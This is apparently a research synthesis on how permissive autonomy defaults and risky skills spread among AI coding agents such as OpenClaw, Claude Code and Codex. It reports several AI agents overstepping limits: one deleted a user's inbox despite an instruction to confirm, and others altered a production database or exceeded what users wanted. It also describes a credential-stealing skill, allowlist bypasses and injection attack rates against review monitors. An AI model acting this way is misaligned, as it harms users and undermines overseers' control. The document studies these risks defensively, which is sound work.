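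Capability is the most common of the three. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked 1,520 ClawHub skills for ten risky combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network, and found at least one combination in 869 of them (57%). The researchers stress that a flag does not imply malicious intent. A skill that emails invoices, for example, needs to read files and send data. Their software also counted a capability whenever the wording or code suggested it, so 57% is probably an overestimate.

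Seddik flags skills as "high-risk" if they include executable files, instruct the agent to take risky actions, or pre-approve tools, so the flags also indicate capability. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that in at least one major agent, pre-approval turns off the confirmation prompts for the listed tools, and that this permission carries over to every repository that installs the skill. Pre-approval is the closest thing in these studies to a permissive default that people copy with a file. Seddik reports the three kinds of flag together, so we can't tell whether skills with pre-approved tools spread more or less than others.

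### Are high-risk skills copied less?

The best evidence of selection against risk comes from Seddik's network. Flagged skills reached 28.6% of repositories, compared with the 41.1% expected under random permutation. The flags are fairly reliable. In a labelled sample of 200 skills, 98.3% of the flagged skills had at least one of the three properties, and 80.9% of the skills with at least one of those properties were flagged.

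The comparison depends on what the permutation shuffles, but Seddik describes it only as a "uniform permutation null". The most natural reading is that it shuffles the flags among skills and leaves the record of which repositories hold each skill unchanged. On that reading, the 41.1% is the share of repositories that would hold at least one flagged skill if flags were unrelated to how skills spread.

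Even on this reading, the figure could be lower without flagged skills being copied less, because people often copy skills in bundles and flagged skills may tend to occur together. Two flagged skills with ten adopters each reach 20 repositories if all the adopters are different, but only ten if the same people copied both skills in one catalogue. If the permutation instead shuffled flags among individual adoptions, the total number of flagged copies would stay the same, so the entire gap would come from this clustering.

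If flagged skills do get fewer copies, the reason may not be that users avoid risk. A skill with scripts is often tied to one project's tools and servers, so it could spread more slowly than a general writing guide because other people have less use for it. A stricter test would shuffle flags only among skills of similar age and topic, and keep skills from the same catalogue together.

The finding therefore moderately supports the view that skills with risky capabilities spread less than others, but only weakly supports the view that people reject them because they are risky. The flags don't measure malice, so the finding is not evidence about it.

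### Capability that brings risk with it

The trend seems to reverse within a single skill's lineage, since owners of modified copies tended to switch to versions that could run commands.

This is compatible with flagged skills spreading less overall. Suppose 20 repositories hold a deployment skill, and 10 of them have a version that can run commands. Another 20 hold a writing guide that cannot run commands. Over the next month, 60 more repositories copy the guide. No new repositories copy the deployment skill, but six of the ten with the limited version switch to the one that runs commands. The share of deployment skills that can run commands rises from 50% to 80%, while the share of all skill copies that can do so falls from 25% to 16%. People who already want a certain kind of skill may prefer the more powerful version, even if most people want a different kind of skill.

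Seddik's result is the most direct sign of selection for capability, but it could have another explanation. Authors may add features over time, and owners who update to the latest version would get the new features whether or not they wanted them. The change would then come mainly from authors' decisions. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need cases where owners could choose between a limited version and a powerful one of the same age.

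If people select for capability, they probably get more vulnerabilities as a side effect. Liu and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 40.6% of skills that included scripts and 24.2% of skills that contained only instructions. Part of this gap comes from the method, because a scanner that looks for dangerous code has more to find in a skill that has code. The scanner also flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills in one sample, although many of them need to handle passwords to work. After a manual review, the researchers lowered the estimate for that category to 21.4%.

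A malicious skill can also spread because it offers a useful function. One skill in the study offered "seamless cloud backup" and had 2,847 downloads. Its script also collected the user's passwords and access keys and sent them to an outside server. People who installed it presumably wanted backups and didn't know about the theft, so its download count reflects demand for the advertised function.

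Edits to copied skills are weaker evidence. In Wu and colleagues' study, a security scan flagged 18.6% of the adapted branches, most often for references to passwords, keys or other sensitive files (13.2% of branches), followed by network requests (5.9%). Wu's team suggest that such content is often a by-product of making a skill more useful, since a skill that connects to a new service usually needs a key for it.

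The 18.6% counts adaptations that added lines flagged as security-sensitive, whether or not those lines made the skill more dangerous. The rules match patterns in the text, and 73.1% of the matches were in instructions or documentation, where a line such as "never upload the password file" could trigger one. More importantly, the figure doesn't subtract the lines that were replaced. When Seddik compared adapted skills with the exact versions people had copied, most of the added security-sensitive lines had replaced lines of the same kind.

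These edits also happen after someone has chosen a skill, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation and can't show whether users prefer risky skills.

### Are popular skills safer?

Three studies compare popular skills with less popular ones, and none of them can settle whether users select against risk.

Liu and colleagues report vulnerabilities in 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 stars and 46.1% of skills from less popular ones. They suggest that community scrutiny gives some protection. But both figures are above the overall rate of 26.1%, which is impossible if the two groups make up the whole collection. The comparison probably comes from the study's sample of 1,218 skills, which deliberately overrepresented rare vulnerabilities and had an overall rate of 38.7%. The stars also belong to the repository, which may be popular for something other than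 its skills, and they give almost no indication of how often people copy from it.

The contrast in the Snyk report is much larger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned the 100 most used skills on the skills.sh registry and every skill they could find on ClawHub. They rated the first three problems in the table critical.

| Problem | Top 100 on skills.sh | All of ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or deceptive instructions | 0% | 2.6% |
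| Malicious code | 0% | 5.3% |
| Suspicious downloads | 0% | 10.9% |
| Unsafe handling of passwords and keys | 5% | 7.1% |
| Exposure to untrusted outside content | 9% | 17.7% |
| Dependence on files that others can change | 2% | 2.9% |

Of the ClawHub skills, 13.4% had at least one critical problem. If the same rate applied to the top 100 on skills.sh, the chance of finding none would be less than one in a million. The two groups clearly differ, but the registry could explain the difference rather than popularity. The researchers warn that they did not scan the rest of skills.sh, which makes the comparison difficult. In *Context Matters* (2026), 46.8% of skills on ClawHub were reported as suspicious, compared with 23% on skills.sh, so skills.sh may look better at every level of popularity.

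Beurer-Kellner's team also treat the top 100 skills as legitimate, and cite the absence of critical findings among them as evidence that their scanner raises few false alarms. They then suggest that the same result is consistent with popularity filtering out bad skills. Supporting both claims would require an independent check of the 100 skills.

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided mixing registries by auditing the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026. It gave 30.4% of them a "conditional" verdict, meaning the skill had discrepancies or needed manual review. Another 59.8% passed with minor findings, and 9.9% passed with none. The paper's headline claim that over 90% of popular skills failed counts the minor findings as failures.

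Guo's team divided the skills into 25 groups of 100, from most to least downloaded, and the share with a conditional verdict stayed between 20% and 35% in every group. If the true share were 30.4% in each group, chance alone would put most groups between about 21% and 40%, so there is no sign of a strong trend with download rank. The comparison could still have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

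The level of risk is less certain than the lack of a trend with popularity, because the measured level depends on which model does the audit. On the 20 most downloaded skills, the model that Guo and colleagues used for the large audit approved 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved only 55%. The audit also left out the least popular skills, so it can't show whether they are riskier, although the researchers claim that popular skills are about as risky as the rest.

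The Snyk and *SkillProbe* results could both be right, because they mostly concern different kinds of risk. Obvious malware may be rare among the most used skills, while ordinary weaknesses and powerful abilities are about as common in popular skills as in moderately popular ones. That would make sense if users notice malware but pay little attention to how a skill handles an access key.

Malware could also be rare among the most popular skills because registries and GitHub delete it. When Liu and colleagues tried to analyse the skills they had found, 17.3% were no longer available, and they suspect that malicious skills were overrepresented among the missing ones. Seddik found that a new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in its first week. A malicious skill that a registry deletes within days therefore has little chance of becoming popular, even if users would have kept installing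 it.

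## How much autonomy do popular open-source agent frameworks grant by default?

Skills and instruction files take effect inside an agent framework, whose settings determine how much the agent can do without approval. OpenClaw turns off both approval prompts and the sandbox by default. Other popular frameworks range from nearly as permissive to much stricter, and several have changed their defaults in the past year.

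### What makes up an autonomy default?

An autonomy default combines at least five settings, and a framework can be strict about one and lax about another.

- Approval rules determine which actions need a yes from a person. An agent may ask about everything, only about commands that aren't on a list, or about nothing.
- A sandbox limits what an action can damage, whether or not anyone reviewed it first.
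- Access to passwords, keys and the network determines how far the agent can reach. An agent that runs commands in its owner's account can usually read any access keys stored there.
- Rules for unattended work determine what happens when an action needs approval and nobody is there to give it. The software can block the action or let it run.
- Written instructions may tell the model to check with the user when in doubt, or to keep going. They influence the model, but nothing enforces them.

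An agent's autonomy depends on whether its commands run in a sandbox as well as on how often it asks for approval. OpenAI's Codex runs many commands without asking, but by default it runs them in a sandbox that limits which files they can change and whether they can use the network. It asks for approval when a command needs more access. OpenClaw also runs commands without asking, but its sandbox is optional. Without it, commands run directly on the computer with full access to its files and programs, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026).

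### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

AutoGPT, an open-source program that had GPT-4 pursue a goal in a series of steps, became popular in spring 2023. By default, it asked the user to approve commands before it ran them (Positive Security, *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container*, 2023). According to its instructions, the user could type "y" to authorise one command, "y -N" to authorise the next N, or "n" to exit. To run it without interruptions, the user had to start it with the --continuous flag. The project's documentation recommended against this mode, calling it "potentially dangerous" and warning that the AI might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise.

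Several later coding agents also have a fully autonomous mode that the user has to choose, and its name is often a warning. Claude Code's flag is --dangerously-skip-permissions. In Codex, OpenAI defines full access as the sandbox mode "danger-full-access" combined with the approval policy "never". Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a "YOLO" mode that approves everything. Barbaste and colleagues describe this mode as intended only for automated scripts.

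OpenClaw also uses the name YOLO, but for its default. An April 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation describes running commands without approval as "now the default host behavior". The host is the computer where the commands run, and the word "now" suggests that the default had recently changed. The default sets "security" to "full", so a command does not have to be on an approved list, and "ask" to "off", so the owner gets no prompt. The documentation shipped with release 2026.5.7 in May describes the same default.

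The sandbox, a separate setting, is also off by default, according to a July copy of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. OpenClaw's *Permission modes*, also from July, recommends a stricter mode than the default for coding agents. In this mode, called "auto", an automated reviewer checks commands that aren't on the approved list. In September, OpenClaw still described the combination of "full" and "off" as "expected behavior, not a bug", on the grounds that under its default model, the operator is trusted.

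By late November, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* listed the same two defaults, but the approval rules were stricter. If a command needs approval and nobody can be reached, OpenClaw now blocks it unless the owner has chosen otherwise. In May, it let the command run by default. Since version 2026.8.1, "always allow" has covered only the exact command in the same directory. Both changes mainly help people who have turned prompts on, because OpenClaw does not ordinarily prompt anyone by default.

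Owners can tighten OpenClaw's approval settings with a single command, which applies a preset called "cautious". OpenClaw then runs commands on an approved list and asks before running any others. The sandbox takes more work to set up. The usual version requires Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, and the owner may have to build the container image. By default, commands inside the sandbox have no network access and can't change the container's system files. They also don't inherit the host's environment variables, where people often keep access keys.

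Strict settings did not always work, either. Suwansathit and colleagues analysed 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 77 concerned the part of the software that decides which commands may run, and 39 concerned the sandbox boundary. Some of the 77 described flaws that let an attacker get around the list of approved commands by writing a command in an unusual form.

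A mode that the AutoGPT project advised against in 2023 was standard in OpenClaw three years later. Because the two projects are separate, this does not show that a default loosened as people copied it.

### Eleven agents compared

Barbaste and colleagues' study of eleven agents shows how typical OpenClaw is. The table below summarises their description of the July 2026 source code, except that the defaults for Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw come from the developers' documentation. A native sandbox isolates programs using the operating system's built-in features.

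| Agent | Behaviour with unchanged settings | Native sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asked before most edits, commands and network use until August 2026; a second model now does most of the checking | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Acts freely inside its sandbox and asks before going beyond it | On by default |
| Gemini CLI | Asks for approval of tool calls | Included |
| Mistral Vibe | Runs read-only commands, such as listing files, and asks about others | No |
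| OpenHands | Depends on a policy: confirm everything, nothing or only risky actions | No |
| Aider | Offers interactive confirmation, with no automated assessment of risk | No |
| Hermes | Checks commands against 47 dangerous patterns, and blocks 12 patterns even in YOLO mode | No, but it can run commands in containers |
| OpenCode | Allows nearly everything inside the project; asks about outside folders, files of secrets and apparent loops | No |
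| Pi | Runs its built-in tools without asking | No |
| mini-SWE-agent | Runs commands without asking, within limits on steps, cost and time | No |
| OpenClaw | Runs commands without asking | No, but it has an optional container, off by default |

The first four agents, all from companies that train models, each asked for approval or used a sandbox by default in July. Four of the other seven, OpenCode, Pi, mini-SWE-agent and OpenClaw, run ordinary commands without approval or isolation by default. mini-SWE-agent is a research program for benchmarks, so its default probably affects few members of the public. OpenCode's default matters more because OpenCode has the most GitHub stars of any dedicated coding agent in the study.

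These agents are permissive, but their developers have considered security. Pi's developers argue in its documentation that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", and Pi lets users add isolation through extensions. OpenCode analyses the structure of each shell command, so that a user who permanently approves one type of git command doesn't also approve the others. Its developers have also written a second permission system that denies actions by default, which would change OpenCode's behaviour a lot if they made it standard.

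Permissive defaults are therefore common among popular open-source agents, but not universal. The eleven products aren't enough to estimate a precise rate, particularly since their developers copy features from each other.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, a commercial product, has also moved away from permission prompts. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), which compares the documentation of four commercial coding tools, lists Claude Code's permission prompts as on by default but removable in autonomous modes. One of these modes, auto mode, was initially optional. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers had to enable it with a flag, and it was off by default in the desktop app.

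Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, a week after Anthropic announced the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). According to Anthropic's documentation from late November, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards. Some organisations and older models are exceptions, and people who had already chosen another default keep it.

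In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It aims to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Farrag and Saber list some of the actions that the classifier blocks by default:

- merging a code change that no human has approved;
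- approving the agent's own code change;
- disabling automated tests;
- deploying software to live systems.

A person can still approve a blocked action. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, so it loosens both the written instructions and the approval rules. Claude still asks these questions when the user's prompt or a skill explicitly relies on them.

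Auto mode is a more permissive default than manual approval, but it may still prevent more harm. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, showed each of them one dangerous command in an ordinary permission prompt. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful in real work. Anthropic was also making the case for its new default. But the gap is so large that human approval, as people practise it, looks like weak protection.

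Claude Code is stricter when it runs unattended. Since version 2.1.302, scripted runs with no permission mode set start in manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged approval in advance. If the settings file in a project copied from a stranger selects the mode that skips permissions, Claude Code ignores that setting and starts in manual mode. The project can still contain rules that approve particular commands.

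### What do people actually run?

A default matters less if most people change it. To find OpenClaw users who had changed the defaults, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (*AgentWorm*, 2026) searched GitHub on 27 April 2026 for public copies of its main configuration file. They found 104 files in 88 repositories and, after removing duplicates, could read 82 of the files. The last two rows of the table are the best evidence about real use, because many of the other files were templates.

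| Files | Number | Restricted commands | Turned on the sandbox | Required a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readable files | 82 | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| Users' backups | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Of the 36 backups, 29 required a login before anyone could give the agent orders, but none limited what the agent could do once someone had logged in.

The zeros are less conclusive than they look. Zhang and colleagues searched for a sandbox setting under "tools.sandbox", but OpenClaw's July documentation puts it under "agents.defaults.sandbox". If the setting was already there in April, the search would have missed people who used it. OpenClaw also kept a second set of approval rules in a different file on the computer that ran the commands, so users could have tightened those rules without changing the surveyed file. Some may have run the whole program on a separate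 machine. People who publish their configurations may also not be typical. Even if the 14 active deployments were a random sample, up to 23% of all deployments could have restrictions and the sample could still plausibly contain none.

The survey is reasonable evidence that few people restricted commands in the main configuration file, and weaker evidence that nobody used a sandbox.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 393 SOUL.md files, the persona files that OpenClaw users share, from the two largest community collections. Of these, 177 (45%) contained some security wording, such as a rule against recording access keys. But a SOUL.md file cannot turn on a sandbox, and neither collection included a configuration file, so copying a persona from them brought no enforced restrictions. Someone who downloads a cautious-sounding persona still runs it with whatever approval settings their installation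 already had.

Files for coding agents seldom declare permissions either. Madatha found explicit permissions in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5%), compared with 33% of the files that automate testing and deployment on GitHub. The figure is rough, since 6 of the search program's 37 matches were false and it may have missed others. Many of the files are instruction files, where people don't normally put permissions. When a file declares none, the agent's own defaults or the user's personal settings apply.

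A declared permission can also make an agent less cautious. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 2,660 public repositories that contained at least two kinds of agent component. They looked for rules that pre-approve a wide range of commands and for tool packages with no fixed version, where a later installation could fetch different code.

| Finding | Share of all 2,660 repositories | Share of repositories with the relevant component |
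|---|---|---|
| Settings that approve a wide range of commands | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Skills that approve a wide range of tools | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Tool packages with no fixed version | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| At least one of these | 15.4% | – |

A typical broad rule lets the agent run any Python program without asking. Since a Python program can do almost anything, this comes close to approving every command. Kapner and colleagues counted the declarations in the files but did not test whether they took effect. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, suspends rules this broad so that commands can't bypass the classifier.

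People's private settings seem much looser than the ones they publish. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. These figures are not directly comparable with Kapner and colleagues' 2.5%, which counts repositories with very broad rules. Still, the difference would make sense if people keep permissive settings on their own machines instead of sharing them with a project.

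If so, we can learn little from public repositories about how much autonomy users grant, and most loosening of permissions doesn't spread through copied files. Claude Code originally asked for permission by default, and many users had already switched away from that default before Anthropic changed it.

### Do OpenClaw's derivatives keep its defaults?

Several companies have built products on OpenClaw, and these could inherit its settings. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) tested OpenClaw and five derivatives from Chinese companies on 205 harmful tasks, such as stealing passwords or deleting files. All six products showed substantial risk. Tasks that involved gathering information about a computer or network succeeded more than 65% of the time on average, although such requests can look like ordinary administration.

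The products may not have inherited their shared weakness from OpenClaw. The tests measured behaviour without isolating the effect of any one setting, and most of the products ran on different models. Any agent that can run commands might do badly on the information-gathering tasks.

The most useful comparison is between OpenClaw and KimiClaw, Moonshot's version of it, because Wang and colleagues tested both with the same model, Kimi K2.5. In tasks that involved spreading to other computers on a network, attacks succeeded 8.33% of the time with OpenClaw and 66.67% of the time with KimiClaw. These percentages would fit 1 and 8 successes out of 12, so the estimates are imprecise, but the difference is probably not due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that KimiClaw is more persistent in multi-step tasks and has looser runtime controls.

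Moonshot also added a filter to KimiClaw's web interface that blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms, such as the location of a system's password file. A derivative can therefore be stricter than its parent about what users may ask, yet allow more once a request gets through.

KiloClaw, another product based on OpenClaw, has a stricter documented default. According to Kilo's *Exec Approvals*, it blocks all commands on the host until the owner sets up a list of approved commands, and by default it asks about commands not on the list. It stores these settings in a file with the same name and location as the one OpenClaw used in the spring, so Kilo probably copied the approval system itself with little change.

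It's less clear whether Kilo tightened OpenClaw's default or kept an older one that OpenClaw later abandoned. OpenClaw's April documentation implied that running without approval was a recent change, and its sample policy for one agent included the same rule about asking when a command is not on the list.

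## Why do permissive defaults spread?

Claude Code's users were loosening its permissions long before Anthropic changed the default. OpenClaw's developers made "no prompts" the default in a single release. Permissive settings can evidently become common without anyone choosing one agent over another. Possible causes include users' dislike of interruptions, inertia, copied templates, the trouble a stricter default makes for people who rely on the old one, and automated checks that replace human approval.

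### Users tire of approving commands

People who have to approve commands all day stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's August announcement put the figure at 97%.

Neither figure proves that people have stopped reading, because most commands are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts, which is stronger evidence of inattention, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The clearest evidence of fatigue comes from an Anthropic experiment in which testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

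People also approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. In a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, puts the share at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (about 9% against 5%), so they had partly moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

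Anthropic cautions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier reprint, 2026) that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may be users adjusting the product to their preferences. Cautious users may also have stopped using the product before their 750th session.

Approval prompts are a bigger nuisance on long tasks. The median turn in Claude Code took about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who leaves an agent for 45 minutes and returns to find it stopped for approval after two has lost most of that time.

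Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

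This is strong evidence that approval prompts are a burden, but weak evidence that people choose agents to avoid them, because a user who dislikes Claude Code's prompts can turn them off and keep using it. In *Auto Approve Broken*, a post on Google's developer forum, Ben_Hardin complained that constant approvals made it impossible to run several agents at once, but wanted to know how to stop the prompts in the same tool.

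### Inertia mostly helps permissive settings

If few people change a default, a popular framework's setting becomes almost everyone's. The configuration files that OpenClaw users published are consistent with this, since only 3 of 82 restricted commands. By contrast, 62% of Claude Code's users had loosened its defaults by June 2026, either by using the mode that skips permissions or by clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command.

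The difference probably comes from what users see. When a tool asks for approval by default, users see prompts many times a day, along with a button for loosening the setting. Users with a permissive default see no such prompts and may not think about approval until something goes wrong. Developers do change settings they notice. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 27% usually kept the AI model their tool selected by default.

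A single change to a default can reach many installations. OpenClaw version 2026.4.2, released in early April, made commands on the host run without approval by default, a change described in one line of the release notes. Zhang and colleagues, citing the project's own telemetry, report more than 40,000 active installations that month. Owners who updated without having set their own policy would have received the new default.

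It is unclear how much the April release changed in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that the default configuration of a 12 March version already ran tools without a second authorisation. The release may have made official what many installations were already doing.

Inertia can also keep employees on a default that their employer chose. According to Anthropic, its customer Garner Health set auto mode as the default for all 550 of its employees. In usage statistics, one administrator's choice can therefore look like the preference of 550 people.

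### Guides and templates may pass settings on

Someone demonstrating an agent has good reason to turn off approval prompts, because audiences don't want to watch a person click "approve". Viewers who copy the set-up copy that setting too. Permissive settings can also spread through templates and fixes that users share. In the forum thread *Auto approvement is broken*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity got tired of waiting for a fix, built an extension that handles most of the approval buttons, and posted links to it. Others had been reinstalling a different user's solution after each release.

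These cases show that people can pick up permissive defaults this way, but not how many do. OpenClaw's documentation includes ready-made commands for running without approval, but the "cautious" preset is just as easy to use.

People can easily arrive at the same permissive setting on their own. On the most natural reading of Anthropic's figures, 43% of active Claude Code users had written a rule that lets the agent run any program in a language such as Python. OpenAI found much the same rule among a sizable minority of its internal Codex users. Coding agents run Python constantly, which gave both groups a reason to write the rule. They probably did not copy it from a common source, because the two products use different settings files.

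### Tightening a default breaks things

Tightening a default can break a script that has run every night for months, while loosening one rarely breaks anything. Metere (2026) applies this reasoning to *enclawed*, a stricter fork of OpenClaw for hospitals, banks and similar organisations. He argues that OpenClaw's developers could not adopt the fork's constraints even if they wanted to, because that would break their contract with thousands of existing deployments. He also thinks a stricter configuration file is not enough, since any upgrade or new plugin could undo it, so he removed the forbidden modules from the code.

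Metere has an interest in showing that his fork is necessary, but OpenClaw's release notes partly support him. On 31 March 2026, OpenClaw began refusing to install plugins, or the extra software that some skills need, when a scan found critical dangerous code or failed to finish. The notes for version 2026.3.31 list this under "Breaking" because installs that used to work might now need an explicit override. Two days later, the notes for 2026.4.2 listed the switch to running commands without approval under ordinary "Changes".

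Lock-in slows the tightening of defaults but doesn't prevent it. OpenClaw went ahead with the stricter installs. When it later narrowed "always allow" to a single directory, it also deactivated saved approvals, so people had to grant them again. Developers can avoid much of the disruption by changing a default only for people who haven't chosen a setting themselves, as Anthropic did with auto mode.

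Nor can lock-in explain why a default became permissive in the first place. At most it explains why a permissive default stays.

### Automated checks can replace approval

A developer may remove approval prompts because another check has replaced them. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that frequent prompts make Codex less secure because frustrated users switch to full access, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. In Codex's Auto-review mode, a second agent, rather than the user, judges any request to act outside the sandbox.

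In an illustration based on 10,000 actions from internal use, Codex carries out 9,280 inside the sandbox, where they need no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. A reviewing agent instead allows 713 and denies 7. After 4 of the denials Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stops to ask the user. In tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial examples of an agent exceeding its instructions.

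Anthropic's classifier had more trouble with real examples. An early version let through 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who skip permissions, but arguably a step backwards for people who check every command carefully.

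Few people seem to do that. In the experiment with planted commands, the classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

Results from real use suggest the same, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the people who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

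The choice of model can also affect an agent's safety more than the permission mode does. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content could make an agent harm its user. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against recent Claude models with all permission checks skipped, and 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol supervised by Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change the 5.83% figure.

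Replacement safeguards explain the changes in Codex and Claude Code much better than the change in OpenClaw, where the sandbox is also off by default. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* says running without prompts is useful only when the surrounding environment is already trusted, and calls asking a human first "noisy for busy agents". It introduces a reviewed "auto" mode but leaves it optional.

Users don't seem to make up for missing approvals themselves. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy that developers gave agents in 11 activities with the same developers' use of 10 safeguards, and none of the 110 pairs showed a significant association.

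Automation can also leave users responsible for checks they no longer make. Farrag and Saber found that Cursor's documentation describes a product that evaluates code and records the result as an approval, while Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating the code.

### Do strict agents lose users?

A strict default need not prevent an agent from becoming popular if the agent is good and users can switch the approval prompts off. Claude Code asked for approval by default until August 2026, yet it was the most widely used agent in Wu and colleagues' survey, at 79% of respondents.

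Some companies expect strictness to attract customers. Kilo documents a version of OpenClaw that blocks commands by default. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Human Operator Approve Every Network Request* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which holds an OpenClaw agent's connection to any unlisted site until a person approves it. There are no public figures on how many users either product gained because of these restrictions.

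Developers also say they want limits. In the survey, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what improvements they wanted and what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. People may not install what they say they want in a survey, but an agent that asks only before serious actions might satisfy both wishes.

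Incidents have had mixed effects. In February, Willison (2026) quoted a user whose OpenClaw agent had deleted their inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting. Five weeks later, OpenClaw began running commands without approval by default. The stricter rules for installing plugins, however, were presumably a response to malware. Anthropic logged incidents, such as an attempt to alter a production database, and tuned the classifier that replaces approval prompts to catch similar actions.

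Knowing about incidents does not seem to make users more careful either. In the survey, 70% of developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavy users hearing about more incidents and approving more actions probably doesn't explain it alone.

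### Selection or a designer's decision?

Only some of these explanations involve selection between variants.

| Explanation | Kind of change | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of interruptions | Selection if people switch to permissive agents or copy them more; otherwise users editing their own settings | Users who get prompts neither leave nor switch them off more often than other users switch them on |
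| Inertia | One designer's decision reaching everyone who keeps the default | Most users of a permissive agent soon tighten it |
| Copied templates | Copying, which is selection only if people copy a template more because it is permissive | Permissive settings files share no distinctive wording or layout with public templates |
| Lock-in | Neither; it preserves a default that already exists | Developers tighten defaults as readily as they loosen them, and few users complain |
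| Replacement safeguards | One designer's decision | Defaults loosen where nothing has replaced approval, or harm rises after the change |

The best evidence concerns users who edit their own settings and companies that change a default for everyone. Both count as transmission in the Price equation. Selection between frameworks may still contribute, because developers watch their rivals. In a blog post, OpenClaw credits Codex as the model for its reviewed mode. But in that case a permissive project borrowed a stricter option, and OpenClaw did not say that it was losing users to Codex.

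OpenClaw's popularity doesn't settle why permissive defaults spread, because the project was popular before its April release. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reports that it had over 114,000 GitHub stars by 30 January, two months before that release. It is unknown whether an earlier permissive default helped it become popular.

### The test that would separate them

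A developer could test this most cleanly by assigning the default at random. New users would all get the same agent and model, but half would start with approval prompts and half without. The developer would then record who leaves and who changes the setting.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, an invented number like the others in this example. After three months, 300 of those who started with prompts have left, and 400 of the remaining 700 have switched prompts off. Of those who started without prompts, 200 have left, and 50 of the remaining 800 have switched them on.

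The permissive share started at 50%. Selection through departures alone would have raised it by about 3 percentage points, to 53% (800 of 1,500). Edits would add about 23 more, bringing it to 77% (1,150 of 1,500). Inertia would also be visible, because 94% of the remaining users who started without prompts would be running without them, compared with 57% of those who started with prompts. A fuller version would also count the new users each group brings in, since departures alone miss any effect on copying.

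Without random assignment, researchers could compare how fast frameworks or forks with different defaults gain and lose users. The projects being compared would need to be as similar as possible in model, features, price and publicity. There appears to be no published study of this kind.

The existing pairs are imperfect comparisons. KiloClaw and OpenClaw differ in their documented defaults, but also in who runs the software and who buys it. *enclawed* offers a closer comparison, because a start-up setting switches the same program between permissive and strict versions. But the strict version also blocks outside services, so a preference for the permissive one might have little to do with approval.

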